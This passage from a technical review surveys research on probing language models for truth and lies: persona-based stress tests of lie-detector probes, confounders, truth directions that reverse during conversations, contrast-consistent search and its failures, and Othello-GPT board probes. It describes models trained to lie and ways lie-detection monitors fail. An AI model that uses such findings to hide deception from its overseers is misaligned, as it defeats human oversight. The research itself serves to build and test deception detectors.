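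Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They added these to true and false sentences about cities, medicines and word meanings, and probed 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The usual probes have only two classes, so they used conformal prediction to let the probes abstain. This method calibrates a classifier on labelled examples and returns every label that it can't rule out. If it returned both "true" and "false", or no label, the sentence counted as "neither". The probes still often classified sentences about invented things as true or false with confidence.

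They then trained a probe with separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". It uses every token in the sentence instead of only the last one, and it transferred better between the three subjects. The "true" and "false" directions were less opposed than the two ends of a single direction would be (a cosine of −1), especially in the probe that transferred best. Pushing activations along this probe's "true" direction also changed the probability of correct words more than that of random words. The effect was about 2.8 times as large as with the difference of class means.

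The third direction also has a confounder, because every "neither" sentence contains made-up words, while the true and false ones contain real names. A probe could detect unfamiliar spelling instead of the model's lack of information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these sentences need further validation and suggest using natural examples, such as events that happened after a model's training ended. Real but obscure places would also help, because a model may have no information about them even though their names look ordinary.

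### Fifteen personas that contradict the facts

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector has to do more than recognise false sentences. Language models complicate this definition because they can play roles. A model that normally says the Earth is round will deny it when asked to play a flat-earther.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes recognise such falsehoods. They wrote 15 prompts, each of which gives the model a persona. Five personas exist in reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, five come from fiction, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the persona but don't tell the model which facts to deny. For example, one prompt makes the model "a staunch conspiracy theorist", and a question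 then asks whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set.

Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as the persona and once as an ordinary assistant. A language model checked that the two answers contradicted each other and that the assistant's answer was right, and the first author then reviewed the questions by hand. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses.

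In this form, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting only the prompt, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt, as if the model had given both in that role. The prompt no longer distinguishes true answers from false ones.

They also built three small test sets, each of which sets truth against a suspected confounder:

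- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz that gives a point for every wrong answer and none for a right one, with most of the earlier rounds answered wrongly. The wrong answer to the next question then becomes more likely than the right one. There are 100 examples of each.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that the model is playing Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The right answer contradicts Nora and the wrong one agrees with her. There are again 100 of each.
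- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The right answer, (13), has the wrong brackets, while the wrong answer, [11], has the right ones. There are 200 of each.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight linear probes from earlier work, which differ mainly in their training data. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. The second row is the researchers' own adaptation of the first probe to a chat format, so nine rows come before their new probe.

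| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
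| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
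| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With separate prompts, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94, which would normally count as good evidence for a lie detector. With a shared prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Every earlier probe also scored below 0.4 on at least one of the three confounder tests. Failures were most common on the compliance test, where eight of the nine scores were below chance and the ninth came from a probe that gave reversed results elsewhere.

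Unnatural answers alone don't explain why the "Did you lie?" probe failed when both answers followed the persona prompt, even though the model would not have given some of those answers in that role. Von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, which again makes one of them unnatural, and there the probe scored 0.991. The answer that fits the instructions and is more likely is the true one under the assistant prompt but the false one under the persona prompt.

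### Training and testing against a confounder

The new probe was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In some training examples, the true answer conflicts with the instructions. One prompt contains an instruction to answer "No" to every question, followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled as honest and "No" as deceptive. All three models gave more than 99% of the probability to the wrong but obedient answer, so the true answer in these examples is also the less likely one.

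Adding these examples raised the AUC with a shared prompt from 0.885 to 0.975, even without the chemical symbols. On the compliance test it rose from 0.105 to 1.000. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect compliance score is not surprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confounder. The score with persona prompts is better evidence, since the training data contain no personas.

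The new probe's AUC with a shared prompt was 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. It also scored at least 0.988 on every confounder test for both models. Fictional personas were the hardest. For the wizard on Gemma 3, the AUC with a shared prompt was 0.693, perhaps because the training text describes Harry Potter's world in so much detail that the model's facts about it are entangled with facts about the real world.

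A test can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results, so a small test can be more useful than a huge one. Suppose a probe detects either whether an answer is true or whether it follows the instructions, and is correct 95% of the time. If a true answer also follows the instructions, the probe has a 95% chance of classifying it as true under both explanations. Ten thousand such answers would leave the odds between the explanations unchanged. But if a true answer breaks the instructions, the chance is 95% if the probe detects truth and 5% if it detects compliance. A "true" reading then favours the truth explanation by 19 to 1, and three independent ones favour it by 19³, or 6,859 to 1.

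Among the earlier probes, the one with the largest training set (129,776 responses) scored 0.032 on the 400 answers of the compliance test. These answers follow much the same template, so they are not 400 independent pieces of evidence.

Tests like this one can detect only confounders that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but 0.171 with a shared persona prompt. Something other than likelihood, compliance or a belief stated in the prompt must have caused the low score. Probes with the same training data also scored differently on different models. The probe with the largest training set scored 0.989 on compliance for Gemma 3 and 0.355 for Gemma 4, so passing a test on one model is weak evidence about another.

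### Whose belief the facts should match

An AUC of 0.171 means that the probe usually ranked the persona's false answers above the true ones. If the probe is meant to detect what the persona believes, this is a fairly good result, because reversing the labels gives an AUC of 0.829. Known facts alone can't show whether the probe worked, because the researcher must first decide whose beliefs the labels represent.

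von Klinski and colleagues chose the default belief, which is what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. They sampled five such answers to each question to make sure. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, although many people wouldn't call an actor's lines lies. Their reason is safety, since a user reads the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it.

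They also dropped every question that the assistant answered incorrectly. This makes the labels clean, but it also means that the truth always matches what the assistant would normally say. A probe that detects the assistant's usual answer would therefore score as well as one that detects the truth. Telling the two apart would require questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

Another approach is to build models whose beliefs researchers can check. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. These models write out their reasoning before answering, so researchers can verify their hidden beliefs by reading it. When Cooney prompted 31 ordinary models to lie, all four lie detectors worked better on more capable models. But on the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A language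 model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Drift during a conversation

A model can also take on a role gradually, without any prompt that assigns one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B through several conversations. They collected yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and paired each with both "Yes" and "No". They trained a linear probe to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

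The probe's overall result is the sum, over all the questions, of its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A positive sum means the probe mostly favours the right answers. With no earlier conversation, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones cleanly. After a short exchange in which the user announced "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers, the sum became negative. The probe might therefore have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give.

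To remove this confounder, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a script written by a language model, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe still separated right from wrong answers to general science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation.

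The model's behaviour changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general questions was 99% before the conversations and 95% after each of them. On questions about chakras, it fell from 78% to 0%. On questions about consciousness, it fell from 86% to 36%, though the "right" answers are less certain, since one question is whether the model has subjective experiences. A conversation that Gemma took part in had much the same effect on the readings as the replayed ones.

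Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. When they used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched depending on which side the model was playing. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect, and one about a conscious language model had a small effect. The content alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal. It seems to matter that the earlier messages present the claims as the model's own.

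The probe's readings tended to change more in larger models. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker effect, and the 4B version showed little change. Contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels, also usually did worse than chance on the questions about the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, and they note that asking the test question might affect which role the model plays.

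These results also raise doubt about whether von Klinski and colleagues' new probe would work in longer conversations. Both groups worked with Gemma 3 27B and trained probes on examples in which the instructions call for the wrong answer. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, this training did not prevent the reversal in such conversations. The new probe might do better because it reads different tokens and was trained on different facts. But von Klinski and colleagues tested it only on single questions, and they name longer conversations as future work.

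## Finding truth by logical consistency alone

A probe trained on labelled statements can learn the labellers' mistakes, and people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for truth without labels. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question, but many properties other than truth also fit this rule.

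### Training a probe without answers

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs both through the model and saves the activation at the last token of each. One text is true and the other false, but the probe is trained without labels that identify the true one.

The two texts also differ in their last word, so a probe that detected only the word "Yes" would give perfectly opposite outputs for them. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This removes what all the texts with the same ending have in common.

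A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first penalty is zero when the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second penalty requires one output to be close to 0. The table shows both penalties for a single pair.

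| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means "yes". In the second row the answer is "no", and the loss is the same.

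The loss is the same when every answer is reversed, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. They note that statements with "and" could show which way is correct without labels. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. A reversed probe would classify A as false, B as true and "A and B" as true, which is impossible.

They tested six models on ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the datasets. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS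 rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find the truth even when a model's output was wrong. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the wrong answers.

### Any yes-or-no property can have the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss itself does not support this argument, because for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe achieves the best possible loss and reads out exactly that property.

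To prove it, let h be 1 for a question that has the property and 0 for one that doesn't. Choose the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

- the consistency penalty is (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0;
- the confidence penalty is 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0;
- the probe's answer is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h.

Neither penalty can be negative, so the lowest possible total loss is 0. The property could be the correct answer, but it could also be whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss for each question.

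A second theorem covers probes with imperfect loss. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ changes a probe's answer to one question. This only reverses the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so its square stays the same. The confidence penalty also stays the same in a corrected version that treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0. Repeating this step can turn any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss.

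The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can express a given property, or that training will find it. But with few training questions, a linear probe can express a great many properties. For most datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions. With one wording per question, that gives 1,200 activations, two for each question, and in GPT-J, one of their models, each activation has 4,096 entries. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can then fit almost any division of the training questions into two groups. They used about nine wordings per question, which makes such a fit harder. But only properties that the network represents should carry over to new questions, so in practice it matters which of those properties the training favours.

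### Random words and Alice's opinion

To find out, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews followed by the label "positive" or "negative". They then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end, at random. Both texts in a pair got the same word, so a probe could achieve the best loss with these outputs:

| Label | Last word | Probe output |
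|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 0 |
| negative | Banana | 1 |
| positive | Shed | 1 |
| negative | Shed | 0 |

A linear probe can produce this pattern only if the network has already combined the label with the last word, as with association and wording in the negated city sentences. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this combination, because the outputs average 0.5 for "positive" texts and 0.5 for "negative" texts.

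CCS identified the sentiment of most reviews without the extra words, but its accuracy fell to chance (50%) with them. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data also detected the word instead of the sentiment. A probe trained with labels still did well, although Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy only on the training data.

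A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, Alice. The prompt described her as an expert on film reviews and then said that she thought the review was positive or negative, with the opinion chosen at random. CCS mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, stating her opinion once did not produce this result, but repeating it several times produced a similar pattern. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may not represent Alice's belief, since it could just be checking whether her word matches the label.

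This explanation doesn't apply to a third experiment, in which Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong topic for any text about a company. The prompt shows her doing this in examples but doesn't give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given on company texts but did well on other topics. The effect was weaker than with a stated opinion, since the other unsupervised methods remained highly accurate on Chinchilla.

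Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem. Representing what different people believe helps a language model predict what those people will write, and their beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help align AI systems, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider class of consistency-based methods.

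### Does truth stand out?

Even if the loss allows any property, CCS might tend to find truth because truth is unusually prominent in the activations. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for this. CCS sometimes worked with a single pair of texts, and probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. They also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. PCA reached 70.1%, almost as high as CCS. This suggests that truth is often prominent, but also that the consistency penalty contributes little.

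Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by removing one penalty at a time. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, removing the consistency penalty lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, while removing the confidence penalty lowered it by 26 to 35. A probe can be consistent by using a direction along which the activations hardly vary, since both outputs are then close to 0.5. The confidence penalty pushes the probe towards directions with large variation, regardless of what those directions represent.

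They therefore looked for directions that are consistent relative to their variation. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the projections of the two activations in pair i, their method finds the direction of fixed length that makes the sum of aᵢbᵢ as negative as possible. A product is strongly negative only when the two projections are large and have opposite signs. The method calculates the best direction exactly, then the next best at right angles to it, and so on, so the result doesn't depend on a random start.

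This method also explained one of CCS's failures. In a dataset called COPA, the model has to choose the likelier cause or effect of an event. The best direction tracked whether the chosen option was pleasant or unpleasant, and identified the right option little better than chance. The second direction was right 70% of the time. Both directions were fairly consistent, and only the known answers showed which was closer to truth. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs data with clear positive and negative cases. COPA shows that the pairs also need to differ in as little else as possible.

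#### Comparison with random directions

Scoring keeps the better of a probe's two labellings, so 50% is too low a baseline. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) instead used untrained probes with random directions, which averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied that CCS reached about 95% in the same settings, with a fifth as many errors, and that the success of random directions was a sign of how prominent truth is. Both points are reasonable, but a score of 75% on an easy dataset is much less impressive when random probes can match it.

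Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had dropped only slightly. This doesn't prove that the model has 20 different concepts resembling truth. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). The two axes are at right angles, but each classifies every text correctly, so they always agree. Burns suspected that something similar explained the result, and asked whether the 20 probes would ever give meaningfully different answers. Questions on which a character's opinion differs from the truth would be a good test.

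Roger also found, in support of Burns, that removing the difference between the average true and false activations reduced the accuracy of new probes to chance. This suggests that the information about truth lies mainly along one direction. CCS did not find that direction, since removing the CCS direction from UnifiedQA lowered the accuracy of new CCS probes only from 92% to 91%.

The probes' answers were often inconsistent too. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is what a probe would get by always outputting 0.4. Probes with losses this high often classified both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. They could still choose the right answer if their output for it was higher. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that CCS has found something that behaves like a probability.

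#### Newer methods and models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, provide some support for the idea that a model's knowledge is easy to find. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer whether or not the model's output was correct. This is evidence that the direction CCS is meant to find exists, but a method still has to distinguish it from other directions that meet the same consistency conditions.

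*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can also predict from one another. It reached 77.0% on school mathematics problems and 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 67.0% and 63.0% for CCS at its best layer. The improvement is large, but the method could find the opinions of one political group instead of the truth, since a model could predict those from one another too.

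In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether prominent features still mislead such methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a statement that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Changing one solution's punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how prominent the added feature is.

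They also used politicians' statements, whose political leaning was a distracting feature that no one had to add. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. These methods included CCS, PCA, a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute, and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers. Labels for easy facts were therefore not enough to solve the problem. Only combinations of many PCA directions avoided it, and they did not reliably do well on the study's other tests.

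### Four standards for a belief

If neither known facts nor consistency is enough to identify truth, a stricter test must combine them with other evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as four standards for deciding whether a representation works like a belief.

Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help explain why it performs well. The standard comes from the philosophy of interpretation, where interpreters make sense of an unfamiliar speaker by assuming that most of the speaker's ordinary beliefs are true. Accuracy is not enough by itself because other properties coincide with truth on the available facts, as we saw when supervised probes failed on negated sentences.

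Coherence means that the readings fit together logically. A sentence and its paraphrase should get the same reading, and a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe shouldn't classify both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true.

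However, coherence alone allows far too many candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that truth in some other possible world is also coherent. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label ten logically independent statements true or false, and each extends consistently to all combinations of the statements with "not", "and" and "or". More complicated logical tests can therefore reject an incoherent probe, but they can't identify which of the 1,024 labelings matches the real world.

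Accuracy would rule out most of those worlds if we knew some of the ten answers, but it couldn't decide between worlds that differ only on the answers we don't know. Uniformity helps by requiring the same method of reading to work across subjects such as cities, numbers and people. If it does, researchers have some reason to trust it on a subject where they can't check the answers. A direction that reversed its meaning between subjects would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the different directions for plain and negated city sentences as weak evidence against uniformity. They would still accept a representation that moved to later layers for more complex sentences, as long as researchers could predict where to look.

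Use means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output, in the way one would expect of a belief. This excludes a direction that matches the truth but plays no part in that decision. In one invented example, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. The expected change isn't always this clear, because it depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs would help an honest model inform its user, but they would also help a deceptive model mislead them.

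All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. CCS was moderately accurate and transferred well between many datasets, but its readings were sometimes incoherent. Removing its direction is also a poor way to test whether the model uses the information, because Roger found that nearly all of the information remained available without that direction.

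High scores on all four criteria would not rule out some confounders, such as whether experts accept a statement. A representation of expert opinion could be accurate on settled facts, mostly coherent, uniform across subjects and useful to the model. It would differ from truth only where the experts are wrong, and a test set labelled by those experts would contain the same errors.

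## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

Researchers can check a truth direction only on questions whose answers someone already knows. In the board game Othello, by contrast, they can check every reading a probe gives of the board, because the moves played so far determine the colour of every disc. They can also work out the legal moves for boards that no real game could reach, which lets them test whether a network uses its representation of the board as well as whether a probe can find it.

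### A network trained only on moves

Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change discs several squares away.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are already full at the start. The training data contained no boards, colours or rules, and didn't indicate which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games.

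The version trained on random games made an illegal move its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. The table gives each probe's error rate on held-out positions, in per cent, at the layer where it did best.

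| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The linear probe does better, but its accuracy improves little when the network is trained. The probe with a hidden layer is almost perfect on the network trained on random games, which led Li and colleagues to conclude that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

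*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* objects that such a powerful probe may be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Comparison with the untrained network partly answers this objection. The untrained network's activations also preserve information about the moves, but the same kind of probe gets a quarter of the squares wrong when applied to them, so the probe can't simply be working out the board from the moves. It could still be combining simpler information that the trained network has already computed, and this turned out to be the likely explanation.

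### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda noticed a neuron that was active on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. This makes sense if the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of the disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that player's discs.

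Three moves show how the two vocabularies are related. In the version of Othello that Li and colleagues used, black starts on D4 and E5, and white starts on D5 and E4. The letter gives the row, and the number gives the column.

1. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black.
2. White plays C6, which traps D5 diagonally and turns it white again.
3. Black plays D6, which traps D5 from the side and turns it black once more.

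| Square | After move 1, white to play | After move 2, black to play | After move 3, white to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |
| C6 | empty | white, yours | white, mine |
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |
| D5 | black, yours | white, yours | black, yours |
| D6 | empty | empty | black, yours |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours | white, mine |
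| E5 | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |

The disc on E4 never changes colour, but its owner label changes every turn. The disc on D5 changes colour every turn but is always "yours". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate either vocabulary into the other without losing anything. Let colour be +1 for black and −1 for white, owner +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and turn +1 when black is to play and −1 when white is. Then

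colour = owner × turn and owner = colour × turn.

Both vocabularies therefore agree with every fact about every game, and no number of additional games could decide between them.

A linear probe can help show whether the network represents a square's color or its owner (the player to move or the opponent), because it can't multiply owner by turn to get color. If the network has a direction for the owner, reading black along that direction is right when black is to play and reversed when white is, just as an association direction reverses on sentences with "not". In the post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that a linear probe trained only on one player's turns was nearly perfect on those turns, and worked reasonably well on the other player's once its output was reversed. Nanda suspects that the earlier probe with a hidden layer read the owner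 and the turn separately, then combined them.

With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer. With the black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a probe with a hidden layer reached 98.7%. The baseline for these results is weak because the linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37%. A properly fitted probe should at least match the 61.8% scored by always choosing the most common state for each square and turn.

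Garg provides a better baseline, a predictor that knows which player placed each disc but ignores every later change of colour. With the labels "black" and "white", it gets 80% of the squares right, more than the 74% Garg gives for the linear probe, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks captures. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the predictor gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%. Most of what the network adds is therefore the effect of captures, which is the hardest part of working out the board.

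The preference for "mine" and "yours" depends on the assumption that a network's own concepts are the ones that are easy to read linearly. This is reasonable because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation. As further evidence for it, Nanda and colleagues found that some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, attend only to one player's moves. But ease of reading doesn't always identify a single concept. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a model of gravity whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It could represent distance nonlinearly or distance squared linearly, and the second may be more natural because Newton's law uses the square. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

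### Changing one square

Even if a probe could read the board perfectly from the network's activations, that would not show that the network uses this information to predict moves. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probe read one square differently.

1. Give the network the first part of a game and use the probe to read the board.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, such as white instead of black.
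3. Change the activation at the latest move in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the probe's confidence in the new state.
4. Let the next layer run, then make the same change there, because some information about the old board gets past the first edit. Repeat this up to the last layer.
5. Work out the legal moves on the edited board. If there are N of them, compare them with the network's N most probable moves, and count both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out.

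After black plays C5 in the game above, white can legally play C4, C6 or E6. If an edit turns D5 from black to white, white's legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 is no longer legal because it would trap no black discs. If the network's top five moves included C6 but not F5, that would count as two errors.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activation,

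x′ = x + αd,

where d is the direction and α sets the size of the change. The table gives the average number of errors per position. The last column scores the network's unedited predictions against the edited board, which shows how many errors to expect if the edit does nothing.

| Edit | With the edit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps, boards that can occur in play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Small steps, boards that cannot occur | 0.06 | 2.59 |
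| Added direction, changing a disc's owner | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Added direction, removing a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Added direction, after move 30 | 0.11 | 1.99 |

The impossible boards are the most convincing part of this evidence. No game leads to them, so a network that only remembered which moves tend to follow which games would have no basis for its predictions. Yet the network's predictions matched the rules about as well on these boards as on ordinary ones.

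The edits still don't settle whether "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours" is the right vocabulary. Li and colleagues' edits, made through a black-and-white probe, worked about as well as the later ones, because on any given turn the two vocabularies describe the same changes. When White is to move, for example, making D5 white also makes it the current player's. "Mine" and "yours" have the advantage of needing only one fixed vector for each square and state, whoever's turn it is. This leaves an experimenter much less freedom than taking repeated small steps or using a learned alignment map, which can re-express the whole activation.

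The effect of an edit also depends on which layers researchers change. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers to change the predictions reliably, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear board representation affects the predicted next move only at certain layers, around halfway through the network.

The network can also find legal moves without the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network increasingly had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. The same was true when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be using a simpler rule. But editing its internal board still changed its late-game predictions, which suggests that it combines several methods. The probes also become less accurate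 near the end of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the probability the network gives to illegal moves also rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Why removing a direction is a poor test of need

A probe may decode information that plays no part in a network's output. Garg cites 2021 papers by Ravichander and colleagues and by Elazar and colleagues on this point. For example, a linear probe reads 73% of the squares correctly from the untrained Othello network's activations, but the network's top move is nearly always illegal.

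A common way to test whether a network needs a property is to remove the probe's direction and see whether performance falls. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

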